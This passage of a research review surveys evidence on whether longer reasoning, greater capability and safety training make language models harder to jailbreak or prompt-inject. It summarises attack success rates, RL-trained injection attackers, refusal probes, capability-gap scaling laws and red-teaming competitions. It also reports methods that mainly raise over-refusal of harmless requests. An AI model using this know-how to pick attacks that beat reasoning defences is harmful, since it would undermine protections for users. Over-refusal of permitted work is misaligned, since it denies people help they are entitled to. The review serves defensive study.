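For GPT-oss-20b, almost all of the protection appeared between low and medium reasoning effort. The attack succeeded 91.2% of the time with 55 tokens of reasoning and 6.9% of the time with 484. Hoang and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's practice of training these models to recall and apply safety rules as they reason.

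GPT-5 didn't follow the same pattern. The attack succeeded 33.7% of the time at low effort but about half the time at medium and high effort, a difference too large to be chance. The 99.0% in the table matches the result for GPT-5 Chat, which the study treats as a separate model, so the drop from 99.0% to 33.7% may not be due to reasoning alone. The low-effort figure also depended heavily on the wording of the attack, since a simpler version succeeded 66.0% of the time at the same setting.

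The measured increase for Qwen 3.6 is large, but its true size is uncertain. Elsewhere in the study, with a different judge, the same attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against Qwen 3.6 models that weren't using reasoning. If that figure is more accurate, reasoning made this model only slightly easier to jailbreak.

Hoang and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, and attacks succeeded between 93.7% and 96.2% of the time at every effort setting. But the model used only about 120 tokens of reasoning at each setting, so the test provides little evidence about whether longer reasoning would have protected it. It does show that developers can't assume a higher effort setting will make a model reason longer under attack.

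More reasoning time can help very little against a stronger attacker. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write prompt injections, first against weaker models and then against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. They tested it on 560 cases in which GPT-5.6-Terra acted as an agent doing tasks such as shopping. With ten tries per case, the attacker succeeded in 48.4% of cases when GPT-5.6-Terra used low reasoning effort, 45.0% at medium and 43.6% at high.

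Yin and colleagues trained the attacker only at medium effort, so an attacker trained at high effort might close even this small gap. Effort also mattered much less than the choice of model. At medium effort, the same attacker succeeded in 93.8% of cases against GPT-5.6-Luna, a less robust model from the same family.

In Zaremba and colleagues' web-page test, by contrast, attack success fell to zero in most settings. The attacks were very different, which may explain the apparent conflict. Zaremba and colleagues inserted a varying number of instructions to write one irrelevant word, which are easy to recognize as foreign once the model examines them. Yin and colleagues' attacker had learned from thousands of successes and failures to make the injected task look like part of the user's request. Longer reasoning may help less when the injected instruction is hard to tell from a real one.

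Anthropic has compared its Claude models with and without extended thinking, its name for longer reasoning, but secondhand accounts of the results differ on whether it makes attacks more or less successful. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* reports that prompt injections in coding tasks had a success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 of 10.0% with extended thinking and 17.5% without it, after 200 attempts. HackerNoon reports the opposite effect for certain indirect injections against the next version, Opus 4.6, where the success rate was 21.7% with extended thinking and 14.8% without it.

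The differences are smaller in two other tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that when Claude models operated a computer, a single attack attempt succeeded 12.0% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking and 14.4% without it. For Mythos Preview, the rates were 0.43% with extended thinking and 0.39% without it. For Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports 0.5% with thinking and zero without it. The Opus tests used Anthropic's additional safeguards, so their results reflect the whole system rather than the model's own resistance.

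## When and why extra reasoning helps

Extra reasoning can protect a model only if the model can make sense of the input and the outcome is still undecided when the reasoning starts. Each condition suggests an explanation for the mixed results. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, argue that reasoning fails when a model has had too little training on inputs like the attacked one. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, present evidence that whether a model will refuse is often settled before it writes any reasoning.

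### Reasoning about a misread picture

The first explanation came from OpenAI's test with altered photographs. The alterations fooled the image-reading version of o1 46% of the time, and the longest reasoning tested reduced this only to 39%.

A small demonstration by McDonald and colleagues suggests why. They asked several vision-language models, which accept both images and text, to describe an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. They gave each description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick a label for the picture. A model with no adversarial training described a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" however long it reasoned. A robust model described a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude chose the wrong bird with little reasoning and the right one with more.

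One hypothesis is that extra inference compute adds more robustness when the components of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. The model doesn't need to have seen the exact combination. For example, a model that has trained on altered images and separately learned to follow instructions may be able to follow an instruction about an altered image.

To test this, the researchers compared three models from one family that differ in their adversarial training. They averaged the scores over four captioning and question-answering tests on attacked images.

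| Model | Adversarial training | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 1.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Brief extra training of the image encoder | 20.1 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Throughout image pretraining and instruction training | 61.5 |

The image encoder is the part of the model that turns a picture into numbers for the language part to process.

In the first experiment, the models had to describe a picture of baseball players with an insulting sentence printed on it. The attacker used gradients to adjust the pixels until the model repeated the insult. In half the runs, the prompt included a rule that text in the image must not influence the answer. The table gives the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to write the insult.

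| Model's robustness | 100 steps, no rule | 100 steps, rule | 300 steps, no rule | 300 steps, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Medium | 7.5 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| High | 13.5 | 21.2 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The rule clearly helped only the most robust model, raising its loss on the insult from 12.4 to 21.1. The loss is a negative logarithm of probability, so if it covers the whole sentence, the rule made the insult about 6,000 times less likely.

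This result depends on an unusual setup in which the researchers had already written the start of the model's answer, a correct description of the players. The model could therefore obey the rule just by stopping there. Without that description, the rule had little effect on any of the models. When random tokens replaced the description, the rule raised the most robust model's loss by only about one point. The experiment also involved no reasoning, and each figure averages only two runs.

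A second experiment increased inference compute by lengthening the prompt. The attacker tried to make the model misreport an object's shape, color or texture, for example by calling a soccer ball a cube. The prompt included a sentence that correctly described the object and an instruction to trust that sentence over the image if they conflicted. The table shows how many steps the attack needed when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 64/255, a quarter of its range.

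| Model's robustness | No rule or sentence | Rule, sentence once | Rule, sentence five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Medium | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| High | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

For the most robust model, most of the gain came from adding the rule and the sentence, rather than from repeating the sentence. Repetition added about 12 steps, within the statistical error. A variant with twice as many runs showed a clearer increase, from 39.7 steps to 61.1. Still, repeating a sentence that contains the right answer is a poor substitute for reasoning. Some successful attacks on this model also reshaped the ball into something like a cube, so its answer arguably matched the altered image.

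In the remaining tests, the three models had to identify 200 altered photographs, with and without writing out their reasoning first. Reasoning raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% for the least robust model, from 56.0% to 65.5% for the middle one and from 62.0% to 73.0% for the most robust. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant. The gains amount to 13, 19 and 22 photographs, and the differences between these gains could easily be due to chance. Two much larger models without this adversarial training, with 72 and 90 billion parameters, gained 5 and 0.5 percentage points from reasoning on a harder version of the test, so size alone didn't make reasoning effective.

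The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the image encoder of a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B. With the original encoder, thousands of tokens of reasoning did little to improve accuracy on the altered photographs. After the researchers adversarially trained the encoder, the same amount of reasoning improved accuracy significantly. Given a photograph of a weevil, the original model wrote that the insect's characteristic snout was absent, while the retrained model repeatedly mentioned the snout and answered correctly. But some versions of the encoder training made the model robust with almost no reasoning, so longer reasoning added little.

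### What carries over to text

Most jailbreaks are easy to read. When a harmful request is disguised as a play, for example, the model can usually understand both the play and the request, so corrupted input can't explain why longer reasoning fails to stop the attack. The corrupted-input hypothesis is more relevant to attacks that use text unlike ordinary training data, such as strings of gibberish.

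Even there, the evidence is mixed. In OpenAI's experiments, longer reasoning usually helped even against embeddings more than 1,000 times the normal size, which must be very far from the training data. For images, the limit on pixel changes gives a rough measure of how close an attack is to the training data. Without a similar measure for text attacks, it's hard to say whether OpenAI's result contradicts the hypothesis.

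If the hypothesis holds for text, latent-space adversarial training should make later reasoning more effective against gradient attacks. Researchers could test this, but no published experiment seems to have tried the combination.

### Predicting refusal from the first token

Ri and colleagues studied jailbreaks directly in four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They gave the models 2,500 harmful requests, most of them disguised, and 2,885 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They used four classifiers to check whether each final answer was a refusal.

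The researchers then tried to predict that outcome from the first token of the reasoning trace. They used a probe, a simple statistical model that reads the numbers inside a larger one. If *h* is the list of numbers in the model's final layer at the first token, compressed to its 100 main components, the probe estimates

$$P(\text{refusal})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Ri and colleagues tested each probe on prompts that it hadn't trained on.

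AUROC measures a probe's accuracy as the chance that it scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliant answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.95 when harmful and harmless requests were tested separately. The first word predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the model's internal activations. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

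The probe shows that the model's internal state contains information about the outcome before the visible reasoning begins. It can't show whether the model uses that information, or whether the reasoning affects the outcome. For example, the probe could be detecting how blatant a request is, which would predict refusal even if the model needed to reason before refusing.

### Cutting the reasoning short

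A resampling test comes closer to measuring the effect of the reasoning. Ri and colleagues generated eight traces for each prompt and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They sampled eight final answers from each cut trace. If *q* is the share of refusals among the eight, their measure of disagreement is the average of

$$4q(1-q).$$

The score is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If each answer were a coin toss, the average score would be 0.875. All four models scored below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace, and their scores fell further as more of the trace was kept. Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning mostly continues in the direction the opening set.

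A low average can hide a minority of cut traces whose outcomes are still undecided. A score of 0.2 could mean that almost every cut trace gives the same outcome about 94% of the time, or that nearly a quarter of them are equally likely to go either way while each of the others always gives the same outcome. Reasoning might matter most in the undecided cases.

The measure also compares answers only with others from the same cut trace, so it can miss a change in outcome caused by further reasoning. If a model always complies when cut off early but always finds the hidden harm later and refuses, the disagreement score is zero at both points.

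Ri and colleagues also looked for swings between refusal and compliance within the traces. Three other language models labeled each sentence as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one swing. The researchers then sampled 100 final answers from just before and just after each swing. The refusal rate didn't change significantly for 71% to 92% of the swings, depending on the model. About three-quarters of all swings happened when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed.

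Some swings that seemed to have no effect may have had a small one. With 100 answers on each side, a change from an even split had to be about 14 percentage points to be significant. Swings with a significant effect nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested. Reasoning can therefore change the outcome, but it rarely did in these tests.

### Turning the reasoning off

To find out what reasoning contributes, Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without, then compared the majority outcomes. The outcomes were the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of request.

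Where the outcome did change, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. With reasoning on, GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. The other three tended to comply with more of both, so they refused fewer harmless requests but were easier to jailbreak. In a separate test, forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point changed little.

In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found an even larger disadvantage for reasoning modes. They gave two models harmful requests, first undisguised and then with six well-known jailbreaks. The table shows the share of safe responses.

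| Model | Undisguised, reasoning off | Undisguised, reasoning on | Jailbreaks, reasoning off | Jailbreaks, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.0% | 97.3% | 75.6% | 52.0% |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 99.8% | 75.0% | 84.3% | 42.1% |

On a second set of harmful requests, Qwen3-8B's rate under attack fell from 64.3% to 41.9% with reasoning on. Wang and colleagues suggest that each reasoning step gives an attack another chance to persuade the model, but they didn't test this. The Qwen3-8B result fits Ri and colleagues' finding that reasoning makes this model more compliant in general.

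The Pangu figures are less reliable. With reasoning on, the model refused 86.2% of the undisguised requests, yet the judge rated only 75.0% of its responses safe. At least 11% of the responses were therefore counted as refusals but also rated unsafe.

An explicit safety instruction helped Qwen3-8B more with reasoning on than with it off, which narrowed the safety gap between the two modes but didn't close it. When the prompt described the model as a safe assistant that should refuse harmful requests, it gave safe responses to 90.8% of the jailbreaks with reasoning on and 98.8% with it off.

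This kind of comparison isn't possible for every recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives results for Mythos models only with reasoning. For Opus and Sonnet models, its figures on malicious computer use average the results with and without reasoning, so any difference between the two can't be seen.

### The share of reasoning about safety

A long reasoning trace may contain very little about whether the request is harmful. In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B harmful prompts at three levels of complexity and labeled each sentence of its reasoning as related to safety or not.

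| Type of prompt | Average reasoning tokens | Safety share when the model refused | Safety share when the attack succeeded | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 371 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
| Indirect request, such as role-play | 712 | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
| Complex request, such as a cipher or logic trap | 1,096 | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

The model did almost three times as much reasoning on the most complex prompts as on the direct ones, but the complex attacks succeeded far more often. At every level of complexity, the model spent a larger share of its reasoning on safety when it refused than when it complied.

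This correlation doesn't show that reasoning about safety causes refusal. A model already likely to refuse would naturally write about the harm rather than the task. Ri and colleagues' results make this explanation plausible.

Wei and colleagues support the causal interpretation with a theorem. They represent a prompt as the average of one harmful concept and *k* harmless ones, so the harmful concept makes up 1/(*k* + 1) of it. In their model, each safety-related reasoning step adds evidence for refusal, and the number of such steps needed to refuse grows at least in proportion to *k*. The theorem relies on a very simplified model of how language models learn from context and assumes that the harmful and harmless concepts don't overlap.

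The RAPO training method teaches a model to begin its reasoning trace with a safety analysis and rewards it for matching the analysis to the complexity of the prompt. A second reward is given when the final answer refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one. On one set of jailbreaks, the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B fell from 62.3% to 7.4% after training. The share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model answered also fell, from 99.2% to 90.4%.

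Removing parts of the method gives better evidence about the role of reasoning. For Qwen3-1.7B, initial training on examples of safety analysis cut the attack success rate from 70.9% to 36.1%. Rewarding only good safety analysis then lowered it only slightly further, to 34.4%, while rewarding only good final answers lowered it to 22.3%. Rewarding both lowered it to 15.8%. Better safety analysis seems to help, but mainly when training also rewards the model for acting on it.

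RAPO's main results probably overstate how well it would handle new attacks, because some training prompts came from the same collection of jailbreaks as the test prompts. Two adaptive attacks still succeeded 17% and 19% of the time against the small Qwen model after RAPO training. The attacker in those tests was a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might succeed more often.

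### Methods that mostly make models more cautious

Ri and colleagues retested RAPO and eight other methods meant to improve safety through reasoning. Three insert reminders or checks while the model reasons, and the other six retrain it. None of the 36 combinations of method and model lowered both attack success and over-refusal, and 32 increased over-refusal.

One of the simplest methods starts the trace with a five-word reminder to think about safety. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, this reminder cut attack success from 70.6% to 30.7% but raised over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.1%. The reminders and checks also usually led to fewer swings in the traces, including fewer that affected the answer. They seem to have pushed the models toward refusal rather than making them weigh the request more carefully.

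The results for RAPO varied widely between models:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 34.7% | 6.0% | 35.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 17.7% | 21.2% | 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 55.4% | 38.5% | 53.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

These figures are much worse than the original ones, but the experiments differed. Ri and colleagues chose harder harmful and harmless requests, and ran the reinforcement learning for three passes through the data instead of ten. They also had to adapt the method to the formats of Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, which may partly explain why it made both models worse on both measures.

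For the other two models, the trade-off may still be worthwhile. RAPO reduced attack success on Qwen3-8B by 52 percentage points and increased over-refusal by 29. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. These results don't show that the model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because a general increase in caution could produce the same pattern.

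### Hidden violations and ambiguous requests

Many of the mixed results would make sense if reasoning helps when the model must work out a fact to detect a violation, such as an instruction's source or the meaning of scattered clues, but does little when a request is borderline. The model may already understand a borderline request and only have to decide whether to allow it.

The long-document experiment fits this well. GPT-OSS-20B gave far more safe responses at high reasoning effort, and most of the gain coincided with better recognition of harm scattered through the document. Ri and colleagues found that reasoning had much less effect on the same model, but their prompts weren't designed to scatter the request through a long document. Some of the long-document improvement could still come from the greater caution that reasoning produces in this model, since the figures don't include over-refusal.

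OpenAI's tests also fit this pattern. Longer reasoning helped o1 ignore an instruction inserted into a web page, but it did not help o1 refuse innocent-looking questions whose answers could have harmful uses. Wu, Xiang and colleagues found a similar contrast in open models. Research on mathematics and similar tasks gives some indirect support. Ri and colleagues cite two studies in which probes could often predict the final answer from the first few tokens on easy questions, but were much less accurate on hard ones.

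The difficulty of detecting the violation doesn't explain all the results. Hoang and colleagues used the same jailbreak on several models, and more reasoning almost eliminated its success against GPT-OSS-20B but made it far more successful against Qwen 3.6, even though the requests were the same. Wang and colleagues' jailbreaks also concealed plainly harmful requests, which reasoning should have helped to expose, yet both models did worse with reasoning on.

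The most direct counterexample is *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), which tested detection itself. Gemini, Claude and GPT models labeled prompts as attacks or harmless, both with and without reasoning. Every model scored higher without reasoning on a measure that combined the share of attacks it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. However, the Gemini and Claude models had at most 1,024 tokens to reason and the GPT models used low effort, so the test provides little evidence about long reasoning. The attacks may also have been easy to recognize without reasoning.

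The altered photographs show a different limit on extra reasoning. Identifying the object took computation, but more reasoning couldn't recover information the image encoder had lost. The difficulty of a problem therefore matters only if McDonald and colleagues' condition holds.

A model that detects harm also has to refuse. In the long-document test, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes warned about the harm but complied anyway. Ri and colleagues cite another study in which poorly aligned reasoning models recognized harmful prompts and leaned toward refusal for most of their reasoning, then lost that tendency just before answering. More time to detect harm would do little for such models. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to recall and apply safety rules in its reasoning, which could also explain the difference between it and Qwen 3.6. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show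 that this training was the cause.

Applying the first-token probe to the scattered requests would test more directly whether the model discovers the harm by reasoning. If it does, the probe should predict refusal poorly at the start of the trace and much better once the model has connected the pieces. Scattering harmless requests in the same way would show whether the extra reasoning improved the model's judgment or only made it refuse more.

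## Statistical comparisons across many released models

A difference in robustness between two models can have many causes. With dozens of models, researchers can check whether robustness tends to rise with capability or training compute. They can also include commercial models that only their developers can retrain. However, developers don't all give their models the same safety training, which complicates these comparisons.

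### How safety training can distort a correlation

Suppose attack success depends only on a model's capability and the amount of safety training it received. Each unit of capability changes the success rate by β percentage points, and each unit of safety training changes it by γ. A straight line fitted to many models, with capability on the horizontal axis, then has an expected slope of

$$\beta+\gamma\lambda,$$

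where λ is how much safety training rises, on average, with each unit of capability. Say that capability has no effect, that each unit of safety training lowers attack success by 10 points, and that developers add half a unit of it for each unit of capability. The line then falls by 5 points per unit, which looks like a benefit of capability. The error can also go the other way. If some of the least capable models had the heaviest safety training, λ would be negative and could hide a real benefit.

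A distorted correlation can still help predict how robust the next model will be, provided developers keep adding safety training at the same rate. It can't show what would happen if a developer made a model more capable without changing its safety training. Comparing models within one family reduces this problem, but models from one developer probably share much of their safety training, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated models.

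### The gap between attacker and target

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) examines the capability of both the attacking model and its target. The researchers had language models attack 29 target models, in more than 600 pairings. The attackers used four methods that rely on ordinary language, such as rewording a request after each refusal or building up to it over several turns. The researchers first removed the attackers' safety training, because models that refuse harmful requests usually refuse to help with attacks too. Each attacker had about 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, and every target received the same safety instruction.

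The measure of capability was MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to law. Random guessing scores about 0.11 on it, and a perfect score is 1. If the attacker scores *a* and the target scores *t*, the capability gap is

$$\delta=\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The gap is zero when the two are equally capable and positive when the attacker scores higher. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted

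$$\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=k\delta+b,$$

where *ρ* is the attack success rate, *k* is how much attackers gain from a wider gap, and *b* sets the success rate of an equally capable attacker. Plotted on ordinary axes, this is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle and flattens out near 0% and 100%.

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.41 on MMLU-Pro and has a fitted *k* of 1.45 and *b* of −0.43. The strongest attacker, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.62, so the gap in logits is 0.49 − (−0.36) = 0.85. The right-hand side of the second formula is then 1.45 × 0.85 − 0.43 = 0.81, which corresponds to a success rate of 69%. The table repeats this calculation for other pairs, with MMLU-Pro scores in parentheses.

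| Attacker | Against Llama 3.1 8B (0.41) | Against Qwen2.5-7B (0.45) | Against Llama 2 7B (0.21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B (0.21) | 14% | 59% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B (0.30) | 24% | 80% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (0.62) | 69% | 99% | 12% |

More capable attackers succeed more often against all three targets, but the targets' own capability doesn't explain the differences in their robustness. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B have similar capability scores, yet Vicuna succeeds about four times as often against Qwen2.5-7B. Llama 2 7B is the least capable of the three and by far the most robust, although its curve fits the data poorly and its figures are rough.

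Panfilov and colleagues attribute the robustness of early Llama models to heavy safety training. They left four of them, the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, out of the overall trend. Among the remaining targets, a sigmoid based on the target's capability explains 83% of the variation in the highest success rate that any attacker achieved (*R*² = 0.83). The exclusion makes sense for describing typical models, but it removes the clearest cases of weak models with heavy safety training, so the 83% overstates how well capability predicts robustness in general.

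### Whether the target's own capability matters

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that more capable models are harder to jailbreak. The evidence for this has to come from comparing different targets, because each individual curve varies only the attacker. The target's score is constant within a curve, so replacing it with any other score would change *b* and leave the fit exactly as good.

The published fits allow such a comparison between small and large open models:

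| Target | Success of Vicuna 7B, a weak attacker | Success of Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 84% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 27% | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 85% |

The large Qwen model resisted the weak attacker much better than the small one did, but the strongest attacker almost always succeeded against both. The large Llama model was no better than the small one against the weak attacker and somewhat worse against the strong attacker.

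The overall trend therefore depends heavily on closed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which outscored every attacker and were harder to jailbreak. These models also had different safety training, and their providers may have filtered some requests. In addition, Panfilov and colleagues tested the open models' capability without letting them reason first, but took the closed models' scores from published results, which probably include reasoning. This would exaggerate the capability gap.

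A curve fitted only to the Qwen2.5 models predicted the results for the closed models well, which is the study's best evidence that capability itself protects a target. However, an exaggerated gap combined with heavier safety training could produce the same match.

### Human attackers and older models

Panfilov and colleagues used the typical curve to forecast how well human attackers will do against future models. They treated a person as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 and used a slope of 1.5. If this person succeeds half the time against an equally capable model, the success rate falls to 24% against a model that scores 0.95 and 7% against one that scores 0.98. Panfilov and colleagues expect human testing to become less effective as models surpass people, and automated attacks to replace much of it.

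The forecast uses a multiple-choice test to measure skill at manipulation. The test is an imperfect measure even for language models, whose success as attackers was more closely related to their scores in social science than in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues also note that people learn from one attack to the next, which their automated methods don't do. A better attack method shifts the whole curve in the attacker's favor but changes its slope little.

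Specialized training can also make a weak model a strong attacker, so general capability can be a poor predictor of an attacker's strength. Yin and colleagues' small model, trained to write prompt injections, succeeded in nearly half of its cases against GPT-5.6-Terra, though prompt injections aren't jailbreaks. A person who uses a capable model to write attacks is also no longer limited to human ability.

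The same curve implies that an existing model becomes easier to jailbreak as attackers improve. Attack success against Llama 3.1 8B rises from 14% to 69% as the attacker's score goes from 0.21 to 0.62. Extending the curve beyond the tested attackers gives 93% for an attacker that scores 0.85. If new targets improve as fast as attackers, the gap between them stays the same, but the gap between new attackers and an old model keeps widening.

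This matters most for products that still run on older models. Someone with a copy of the weights has less need for a jailbreak because they can remove the safety training directly, as Panfilov and colleagues did with their attacker models. The researchers recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

### What *Safetywashing* found

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines which safety tests mainly measure general capability. Two of the studies discussed so far cite it for opposite conclusions. Zaremba and colleagues cite it as evidence that robustness to jailbreaks falls as pretraining compute grows, and Panfilov and colleagues as evidence that jailbreaks succeed less often on capable models.

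One study combined 12 ability tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. It then used Spearman correlation to measure how closely the models' ranking on this score matched their ranking on each safety test. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The study also ranked the models by training compute, which it could estimate for 21 of them, and made the same comparison.

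| Attack | Correlation of robustness with capability | Correlation of robustness with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading questions (ANLI) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Altered text (AdvGLUE) | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Stronger text alterations (AdvGLUE++) | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Jailbreaks refined by a language model | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Gradient attack (GCG) | −0.28 | −0.09 |

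Ren and colleagues counted failed attacks, so a higher score means a safer model. The negative numbers therefore mean that more capable models were somewhat less robust to jailbreaks. Zaremba and colleagues report this result correctly, but Panfilov and colleagues reverse it, perhaps because they took the minus sign to refer to attack success.

However, the evidence for a decline is weak. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to exceed about 0.39 in magnitude with 26 models, or about 0.43 with 21. Only one of the six jailbreak correlations meets its threshold, and it is with capability rather than compute.

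Whether more capable models are more robust depends on the kind of attack. The first three tests have right answers, and a model can fail them because the task is too hard. Capability correlates at 0.62 with scores on the ordinary version of the AdvGLUE tasks, so the attack adds little to what the test measures. Jailbreak tests measure whether a model refuses. A capable model may follow a complicated disguised request better or write a more useful harmful answer, and a weak model can look robust because it does neither.

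*Safetywashing* also used fixed sets of jailbreaks that weren't adapted to each model. Panfilov and colleagues' attackers did adapt to their targets, and they had low success rates mostly against closed models released after *Safetywashing*. Capability may therefore have given the earlier models little protection and the later ones more. Differences in safety training could also explain why the results differ.

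### Competitions and agent tests

Human attackers also adapt to each model, and competitions can recruit many of them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules. The 44 scenarios included a medical clerk guarding patient records and a sales agent bound by price limits. Participants could attack the agent in conversation or hide instructions in material it would read. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every scenario.

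Raw success rates from a competition depend partly on who attacks which model and when. The organizers warn, for example, that o3 may look worse because it joined late. For a more even comparison, they selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. They then compared each model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with how often attacks developed on other models succeeded against it.

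More capable models tended to be somewhat more robust, but there were large exceptions. The organizers describe GPT-4.5 as about ten times the size of GPT-4o and more capable, yet it wasn't proportionally more robust. o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. This comparison may overstate o4-mini's robustness, because o4-mini wasn't in the competition and nobody had developed attacks against it.

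More inference compute made little difference. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust, and longer reasoning barely helped o3-mini. These comparisons are useful because the model and its safety training stay the same. The organizers also note that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering, was not correspondingly more robust than the Gemini models in the test that don't, but those models differ in much more than reasoning. The organizers call the evidence on inference compute inconclusive.

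A later Gray Swan competition produced similar results for newer models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, whose names the organizers hid. To succeed in most scenarios, an injection had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability was only weakly related to robustness, and a model's family and training method mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst even though it was one of only three models with reasoning turned on. Gray Swan has since held several more rounds, the latest in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

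Automated tests can give every model the same attacks. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models as agents on 40 computing tasks, with malicious instructions planted in files, settings or program output. Across 26,220 attacked runs without added defenses, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% by model. Attack success had a correlation of −0.28 with MMLU-Pro score, which therefore accounted for about 8% of the variation, too little to distinguish from chance with 19 models.

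Attack success was more closely related to how many steps a model took on the same kind of work without an attack, with a correlation of about 0.50. Some other difference between the models probably explains this, rather than longer runs exposing agents to more planted instructions, because for any given model, the number of steps a task took was unrelated to attack success. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of its runs, so a low attack success rate on this test may mean that an agent ignored the injection, never reached it, or couldn't carry it out.

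### Why seven models are too few

Chance can affect results even more when a comparison includes only a few models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five developers on 250 prompts each, including direct requests, role-play, hypothetical framing and encoded text. The Spearman correlation between size and attack success was −0.64, so larger models tended to be more robust. With only seven models, however, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong in either direction about 12% of the time (*p* = 0.12).

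Niloy and Rahaman's data don't show whether size predicts robustness, although they conclude that it doesn't. A rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.94 to 0.22, which covers everything from a very strong benefit of size to a slight disadvantage. If the true correlation were −0.64, a study would need about 17 models for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The result also depends on what counts as a success. The main figures include responses that the judge rated only partly harmful, which made up most of the total. Counting only fully harmful responses changes the correlation to about +0.32, which makes larger models look slightly less robust. The judge was Phi-4, which was also the largest model in the test and so graded its own answers. Niloy and Rahaman made only a preliminary check of its ratings against human ones, and the non-expert who did the human rating found much lower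 rates of harm.

A simpler judge, which looked for stock refusal phrases, put the success rate against Llama 3.1 8B at 40.8% instead of 18.4%. At least 49 of the successes it counted for that model were refusals it had missed because they contained curly apostrophes instead of straight ones.

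## Security tests of deployed systems

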